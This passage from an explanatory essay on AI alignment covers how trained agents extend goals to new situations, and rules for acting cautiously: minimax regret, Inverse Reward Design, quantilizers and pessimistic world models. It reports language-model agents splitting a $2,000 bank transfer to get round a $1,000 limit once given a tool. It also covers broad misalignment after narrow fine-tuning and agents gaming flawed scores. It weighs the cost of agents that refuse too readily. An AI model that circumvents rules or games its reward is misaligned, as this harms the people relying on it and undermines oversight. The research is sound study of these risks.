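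DivDis works best when about half the pictures are mixed, which follows from the formula. With only 10 per cent mixed, the two correct classifiers agree on 90 per cent of the pictures and have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits, so the training pushes the heads away from the right answer. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a related method, D-BAT, which trains models to disagree as much as possible on new data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared the two methods and found that both depend heavily on the mix of unlabelled data and that neither is best in every case. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposed learning concepts that differ on only some of the new inputs.

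The designers have to choose how much the candidates should disagree before they know how often the features will separate, and that choice affects which candidates a person sees.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described a version of the HappyFaces problem that involves a new action. An AI gets rewards for pictures labelled "happy", then becomes able to change the text on the pictures it produces. The benchmark leaves out this step and supplies the mixed pictures directly. Aligned AI hopes eventually to detect the ambiguity from a single picture, or even a predicted one.

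### Which goal training produces

Designers can also change the training so that pursuing the wrong goal earns little reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied mazes in which a mouse usually finds cheese in the top left corner. Suppose the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99 per cent of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99, so ordinary training may never correct it.

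Their alternative uses an adversary that selects the levels where the mouse has the most regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels. This basic version of the theorem assumes the agent can see the whole level.

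Ordinary training worked only when about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some at lower rates. But in a harder game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The approach assumes that designers can build levels in which the two goals conflict and give the right reward there. That assumption is reasonable for the cheese game, but the adversary can't select a level that depends on a move nobody has put into the simulator.

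Training gives an agent some attitude to unfamiliar things even if designers don't intervene. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents learned one goal and others learned two in turn. Brown and Young then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and the objects included colours and shapes that never appeared in training. They gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

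The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained into them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with Langosco and colleagues' yellow gem, so neither preference is a safe general rule. Values from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, and reversing the order of two goals could substantially change the final preferences. Training in effect sets k, the undetermined number in the earlier proof, but the value depends on which features the network learns easily and what it learned first, and neither is a reason to think the value is right.

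### Values in language models

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for the same problem. The model reads about a user who, for example, keeps choosing a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. It then predicts whether the user would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. Across nine models, the models predicted the choice that matched the user's moral value only 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them to look for the underlying value raised the figure to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25.

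The result is striking, but both answers fit the examples perfectly, and a user might care more about tone. People who checked the questions predicted the expected choice 91 per cent of the time, but their task was easier because they had been told which value the user held. The benchmark tests whether a model can infer someone else's values from a prompt, which may differ from how the model extends goals it learned in training. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones.

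Training a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior much more widely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists cases in which language models became broadly misaligned after further training on narrow data, such as harmful advice or even unpopular tastes in art. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a method for removing unwanted correlations learned in such training while keeping the underlying features.

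Safe behaviour also seems to extend to new tasks less easily than skill does. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a teacher that performed tasks safely or one that ignored safety. The agents included a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder on new tasks.

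Slutzky and colleagues also proved, for a simple type of control system, that a small change in the task can change the best safe behaviour much more than it changes the best behaviour without safety requirements. When this happens, examples from similar tasks are a poorer guide to safe behaviour. This suggests that more training on familiar tasks may not be enough, although the experiments measured imitation errors rather than harm. They also tested agents on new tasks without giving them new actions.

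### Giving a model tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing new affordances, reported in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They asked two language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers.

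Without the tool, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. With it, Llama broke them or tried to in 63 per cent of plain requests and 85 per cent of requests that described the transfer vaguely, for instance as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0 and 76 per cent. In one case, a model without the tool refused to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000.

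Some of this increase is built into the design, since a model can't make a forbidden transfer without a tool. The change from refusing a request to carrying it out is better evidence, because the model could have refused both times. Even without tools, Mistral's written answers broke the rules in up to 18 per cent of cases for some kinds of request. Both models are old and the experiment covers only one task, so the rates are weak evidence of how current systems behave.

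The experiment also differs from the robot's problem because the bank's rules explicitly covered large transfers and splitting, whereas the robot's goal gave no value to the neighbour's coins. The models failed to apply a rule they already had, so an agent may misuse a new action even if its designers have correctly specified what it should do. The tool was new to the conversation but perhaps not to the models, because developers commonly train language models to use tools.

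*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, using 144 tasks with simulated tools. Researchers trained models to use the tools safely, then trained them to be more helpful, and the models kept 84 per cent of their safety gains. This is evidence that safe habits can survive further training, but not that they extend to unfamiliar kinds of tools.

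None of these experiments gave a trained agent a new action whose result its goal had never covered. Researchers could do this in CoinRun by adding a second player, whose coins lie behind a wall, and then giving the agent a new move that breaks through walls. They could check whether a method like ACE produced "get any coin" and "get only your own coins" as separate candidate goals before the agent first used the move. But to score the agent's choice between these goals, they would have to decide for themselves what the other player's coins were worth.

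## Acting cautiously when the extensions of a goal disagree

An agent may have to act before anyone has decided what another player's or a neighbour's coins are worth. Acting cautiously means limiting possible losses while it is unclear which extension of the goal is right. This determines only what the agent does for now, whereas a conservative extension gives it new preferences. The agent needs a list of plausible extensions and a rule for choosing an action when they disagree, and different reasonable rules can lead to different actions from the same list.

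### Three drugs and three extensions

Suppose an agent chooses one drug for a whole hospital ward. Its utility function gives 1 to each patient who makes an ordinary recovery and 0 to each who stays ill. The familiar drug cures five patients. A new world model adds two drugs. Drug X would cure 12 patients but leave three of them deaf, and drug Y would cure seven but leave one without a sense of smell.

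The old function doesn't cover patients who recover but lose a sense, so the agent considers three extensions. One counts cures and ignores lost senses. A mild one subtracts 1 for each patient who loses a sense. A severe one subtracts 5 for lost hearing and 3 for a lost sense of smell.

| Action | Cures only | Mild | Severe | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar drug | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
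| New drug X | 12 | 9 | −3 | 6 | −3 | 8 |
| New drug Y | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.7 | 4 | 5 |

An agent that averages the extensions with equal weights picks X. The worst-case rule compares the actions' lowest scores and picks the familiar drug. Minimax regret picks Y, which scores at most 5 below the best drug under each extension.

The choice based on the average is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If the agent raises the weight of the severe extension from 33 to 37 per cent and splits the rest equally, it switches from X to Y.

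Now suppose the new model also shows that four of the five patients cured by the familiar drug relapse at home, where the agent has never seen them. The familiar drug then scores 1 under every extension, because a patient who is ill again is an old outcome. The worst-case rule now picks Y, which beats the familiar drug under all three extensions, so the agent can drop the familiar drug without knowing which extension is right. If it followed the advice to keep steering the plane as normal, it would keep using the familiar drug.

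These comparisons make sense only if the extensions share a scale, which utilities often don't. For example, someone torn between two moral theories could multiply one theory's utilities by a thousand without changing which action is best under that theory. But here all three extensions assign 1 to an ordinary recovery and 0 to continued illness, and two fixed points determine the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do on a thermometer.

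Agreement on old outcomes matters because it rules out shifting the extensions' scores by different amounts, which can change the worst-case rule's choice. For example, if we subtract from each extension's scores the score it gives Y, each extension still ranks the drugs as before, and averaging still picks X. But Y now scores 0 under every extension, while the familiar drug scores −2, −1 and 1, so the worst-case rule switches from the familiar drug to Y.

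### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the worst-case rule to a simulated robot. Its designer, Alice, writes a reward function for reaching a target over dirt and grass, and forgets that there might be lava. The robot treats her function as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind. If w̃ is the set of weights she wrote and w is a candidate for the weights she really wants, then

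P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(b · w·φ̃) · P(w) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ lists how much of each terrain the robot would meet on the training map if it followed w̃, and b is larger when Alice is better at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for how well other designs would have done. The training map has no lava, so Alice's design gives no evidence about the weight on lava. The robot then samples some candidate values of w and takes the route whose lowest score across them is highest.

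For example, suppose each step earns a reward of −1. A dirt route takes ten steps, and a shortcut takes six, two of them on lava. If each step on lava might add −20, 0 or 20, the shortcut scores −46, −6 or 34. Its average of −6 is better than the dirt route's −10, so a robot that averages crosses the lava. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, averaging over reward functions is the same as planning with one average function, so the uncertainty has no effect. The worst-case rule scores the shortcut at −46, so a robot that follows it takes the dirt route.

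In their experiments, the cautious robot generally avoided the lava. It did so even in a harder version that had no feature for lava and gave the robot only 50 numbers for each patch of ground, although it did less well if it first had to classify each patch as dirt, grass or target. This partly answers the worry about the varnished floor, because the robot can still be careful when a designer forgets a feature, provided the difference shows up in its raw readings.

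Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to give their candidates a common reference point. They tried the starting position, the average conditions on the training map, and the other available routes. The training-map average worked best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on their method, lists comparison with a baseline as one way to make a robot avoid risk.

The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including, in their example, a giant pot of gold.

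### For and against the worst case

If the familiar action leads only to old outcomes, it has the same score under every extension, so the worst-case rule never picks an action that scores below it under any extension on the list. This guarantee covers only the listed extensions. The earlier proof allowed the new outcome to have any value k, however low. If the list contains every such extension, any new action has no lower limit on its worst-case score, and the agent never takes one. Designers therefore have to leave out the absurd extensions.

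A commenter on Demski's post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* observed that the list of extensions does not have to include the right one, as long as any action the right one would rule out is also ruled out by at least one extension on the list.

In 2021, Armstrong argued in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that a careful average is usually better than the minimum. Anyone with a reason to fear a particular outcome can estimate how bad it would be and include that in the average, which can then trade it off against other things. The minimum can't make that trade-off, and it can go badly wrong when things are already bad. Suppose the robot's charger hums all night, and because the hum wakes the neighbour, one extension scores every available action at −50 except one. That action runs the battery flat and loses all the owner's coins, and it scores −49. The worst-case rule picks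 it however many coins there are. The familiar action doesn't provide a floor here, because the old function doesn't cover its results.

A commenter replied with the case of a driver crossing a minefield. If an opponent placed the mines to do the most harm, the driver should plan for the worst arrangement. This defence of caution seems limited, because nobody chooses the right extension of a goal in order to hurt the agent. A milder version does apply, because an agent that searches many new actions for the highest score tends to find the ones it has overrated. Suppose ten new actions are each really worth 4, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The chance that at least one appears to be worth 9 is 99.9 per cent, and the agent would prefer that action to a familiar one worth 5.

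Averaging doesn't remove this problem. Demski once thought that averaging dealt with one form of Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to fail once someone optimises it), but he retracted the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. In the discussion, he gave the example of an agent that is equally unsure whether its goal is paperclips or staples. It has no reason to make some of each, so if staples are slightly easier to make, it makes only staples. He also thought that extensions learned from the same data should overlap a good deal, which makes it harder to satisfy one and completely fail another, but he doubted that this was enough. In the drug example, the extensions agree completely on old outcomes, yet X scores 12 under one and −3 under another.

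On balance, Armstrong's argument works when people can estimate the weights. The record gives no weights for a truly new outcome, and a rule that needs only a list of extensions requires less information. But leaving absurd extensions off the list is already a rough way of weighting them.

### Quantilizers

An agent could also stay close to familiar conduct and push only a limited distance towards its goal. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a base distribution, such as how often a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

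Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. If a person would cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is very probably safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple.

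Suppose a doctor would prescribe the familiar drug 98 per cent of the time, X 1 per cent and Y 1 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks the drugs by their average scores would prescribe the familiar drug 80 per cent of the time, X 10 per cent and Y 10 per cent. Its expected score under the severe extension is 4.1, well above the −3 from always choosing X.

But if the doctor had never heard of X, its base probability would be zero, and the quantilizer would give it zero probability too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, reports Taylor's proof that an agent loses every guarantee if it gives any weight to an action with zero base probability, because the flaws the designer forgot could be arbitrarily bad there. A quantilizer based on past conduct is therefore safe around new actions only because it never takes them. To let it take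 them, someone has to choose a base distribution that includes them, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to find a trustworthy one.

Carey also showed that the guarantee fails if there is no limit on how much better an action can be than its stated score. In three simulated games, agents that maximised a flawed score did badly. One agent was meant to walk, but its score measured how far it leaned, so it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

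MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that the bound multiplies with each choice, so three choices in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Later assessments are sceptical. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the limit to reduce performance too much for the safety it adds, because it applies to everything the agent does. The paper also describes training for minimax regret, which may generalise better, but reports that hardly anyone has tested such methods on the most capable systems. In a discussion of a proposal by the research group Forethought to make AIs risk-averse, one of the proposal's supporters said that training a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

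### Pessimism about world models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious by having it predict reward pessimistically. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent, then chooses the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to beat this pessimistic forecast by a random margin, or if the forecast is zero.

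They proved that such an agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened. Let E be the event, such as a patient going deaf, and let μ be the true model. Now consider a model μ_E that matches μ until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. Both models fit everything the agent has seen, so no past observation favours one over the other. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that is sure to cause E at once has a worst case of zero. The agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E first is at most

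(1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the initial probability of the true model and c is how probable μ_E was relative to it.

The proof relies on the fact that old observations can't determine what a new outcome is worth, which is also what caused the problem. It doesn't require anyone to describe E in advance. But the necessary pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 5 per cent requires a β of 0.9999995.

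Despite its caution, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. It can also outperform the mentor: if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better one. The main obstacle is that nobody can compute the full method except for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter also cite an earlier experiment in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

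The guarantee covers only outcomes that the mentor's actions have not already led to. Once a doctor has prescribed X and a patient has gone deaf, deafness has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again.

### When to be cautious

Armstrong objects that nothing in q or β reflects how much caution a particular situation needs. He proposes that an agent should become more cautious the more its goal splinters. His measure of splintering, from the discussion of smiles and health, works well here. With only the familiar drug available, all the extensions agree and the measure is 0. Once X and Y are available, the best action under each extension scores 12, 9 or 5, for an average of 8.7. The best single action averages 6 across the extensions, so the measure is about 2.7.

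The agent can score each action by a mixture of its average and its worst case, giving the worst case more weight as splintering increases. In the drug example, the agent picks X if the worst case gets less than about 5 per cent of the weight, Y if it gets between 5 and 40 per cent, and the familiar drug if it gets more than 40 per cent. Armstrong suggests something similar for broad moral requirements, with a softened minimum that becomes stricter as the world grows less like the training examples.

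This seems better than a fixed level of caution, because the agent can act freely in ordinary cases. But as before, it works only if the agent's model has the features that matter.

An agent can also avoid situations where the extensions disagree. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong applies this to his example of a race of willing slaves. Once they exist, it's unclear whether anyone should change them, so he thinks it would be better not to create them. His rule automatically penalizes situations where the parts of a strong preference no longer occur together, though other considerations can outweigh that penalty.

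A commenter worried that this approach favors whatever values people happen to have, since people in a different society might say the same about ours. Armstrong accepted some bias towards present values, because those are the values he is trying to work out. He denied that it would allow only changes that make nobody worse off.

### Asking, waiting and quitting

The measure of 2.7 is also the most an answer is worth. Knowing which extension is right would raise the agent's expected value from 6 to 8.7, so the agent should ask as long as asking loses less than the value of 2.7 ordinary cures.

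Asking questions can't remove every disagreement. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, one commenter expected the agent to keep asking until the remaining extensions agreed about the choices it faced. Demski replied that at some point further investigation isn't worthwhile, and the agent then has to act despite whatever disagreement is left. People may also have no answer ready, as when a ward's patients have never thought about trading their hearing for a cure.

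In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help or do something safe. Plaut's group tested an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin had moved, and let it hand control to a mentor. Sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar images did no better than asking at random. One of the best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it usually asked if a level was taking too long. As Plaut recognises, this works because running to the wrong end of a level does no harm. An agent that had chosen the wrong drug would need to ask earlier.

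The group also told 12 language models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Across 144 tasks with simulated tools, safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment didn't test a prompt that only asked the models to be safe, so the option to quit may not explain the gain.

Some uncertainty can't be safely reduced by trying things. In what Plaut calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action brings a high reward for ever and another brings nothing for ever, and the agent can't tell which is which until it is too late. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that can ask a mentor for help can perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, provided that it can recognise how similar two situations are and that what it learns in one carries over to similar ones.

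In 2026, Liaw and Plaut proved a related result for an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain and earn 0. They assume that the reward for acting changes gradually as situations become less familiar. For example, if acting earns 1 in a fully familiar situation and loses at most 0.1 for each unit of distance from it, acting can't do harm within ten units. This assumption may not hold for new affordances, because the robot may only have to push the wall panel slightly harder than before to end up in someone else's home.

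### The price of caution

The most obvious drawback of caution is that the agent gives up benefits. If ignoring lost senses is right, choosing the familiar drug over X leaves seven more patients ill. The problem grows with the number of extensions. Suppose a new action has a 90 per cent chance of beating the familiar one under each extension, independently of the others. With 20 extensions, it has only about a 12 per cent chance of beating the familiar one under all of them, so an agent that requires this will reject most improvements.

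Refusing to act also has consequences. Liaw and Plaut's agent always has a harmless alternative, but an agent treating a ward of sick patients does not. The agent may also learn from its new model that a familiar action has been doing harm all along, as when the robot's searches were waking the neighbour. So a cautious agent should recalculate the results of its old actions before using them as a safe baseline. The worst-case rule does this automatically in the drug example, whereas imitation and quantilization with an unchanged base distribution do not.

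Finally, whether an action is familiar depends on how it is described. An agent that has prescribed tablets a thousand times can describe X as another tablet, which gives it a high base probability, or as a drug that nobody has used, which gives it a base probability of zero. Too specific a description is just as bad, because nobody has ever prescribed even the familiar drug on today's date. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the models' initial probabilities determine how much each description counts. An event that is simple to describe usually has a larger c, so the agent respects the lack of a precedent for it at a lower β.

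That is a sensible default for dates, but simplicity depends on the model's vocabulary and doesn't always match what people care about. People can choose a good description for drugs because they know that two similar tablets may have very different side effects. For an action nobody has considered, they may not yet know which features make it different from the old ones.
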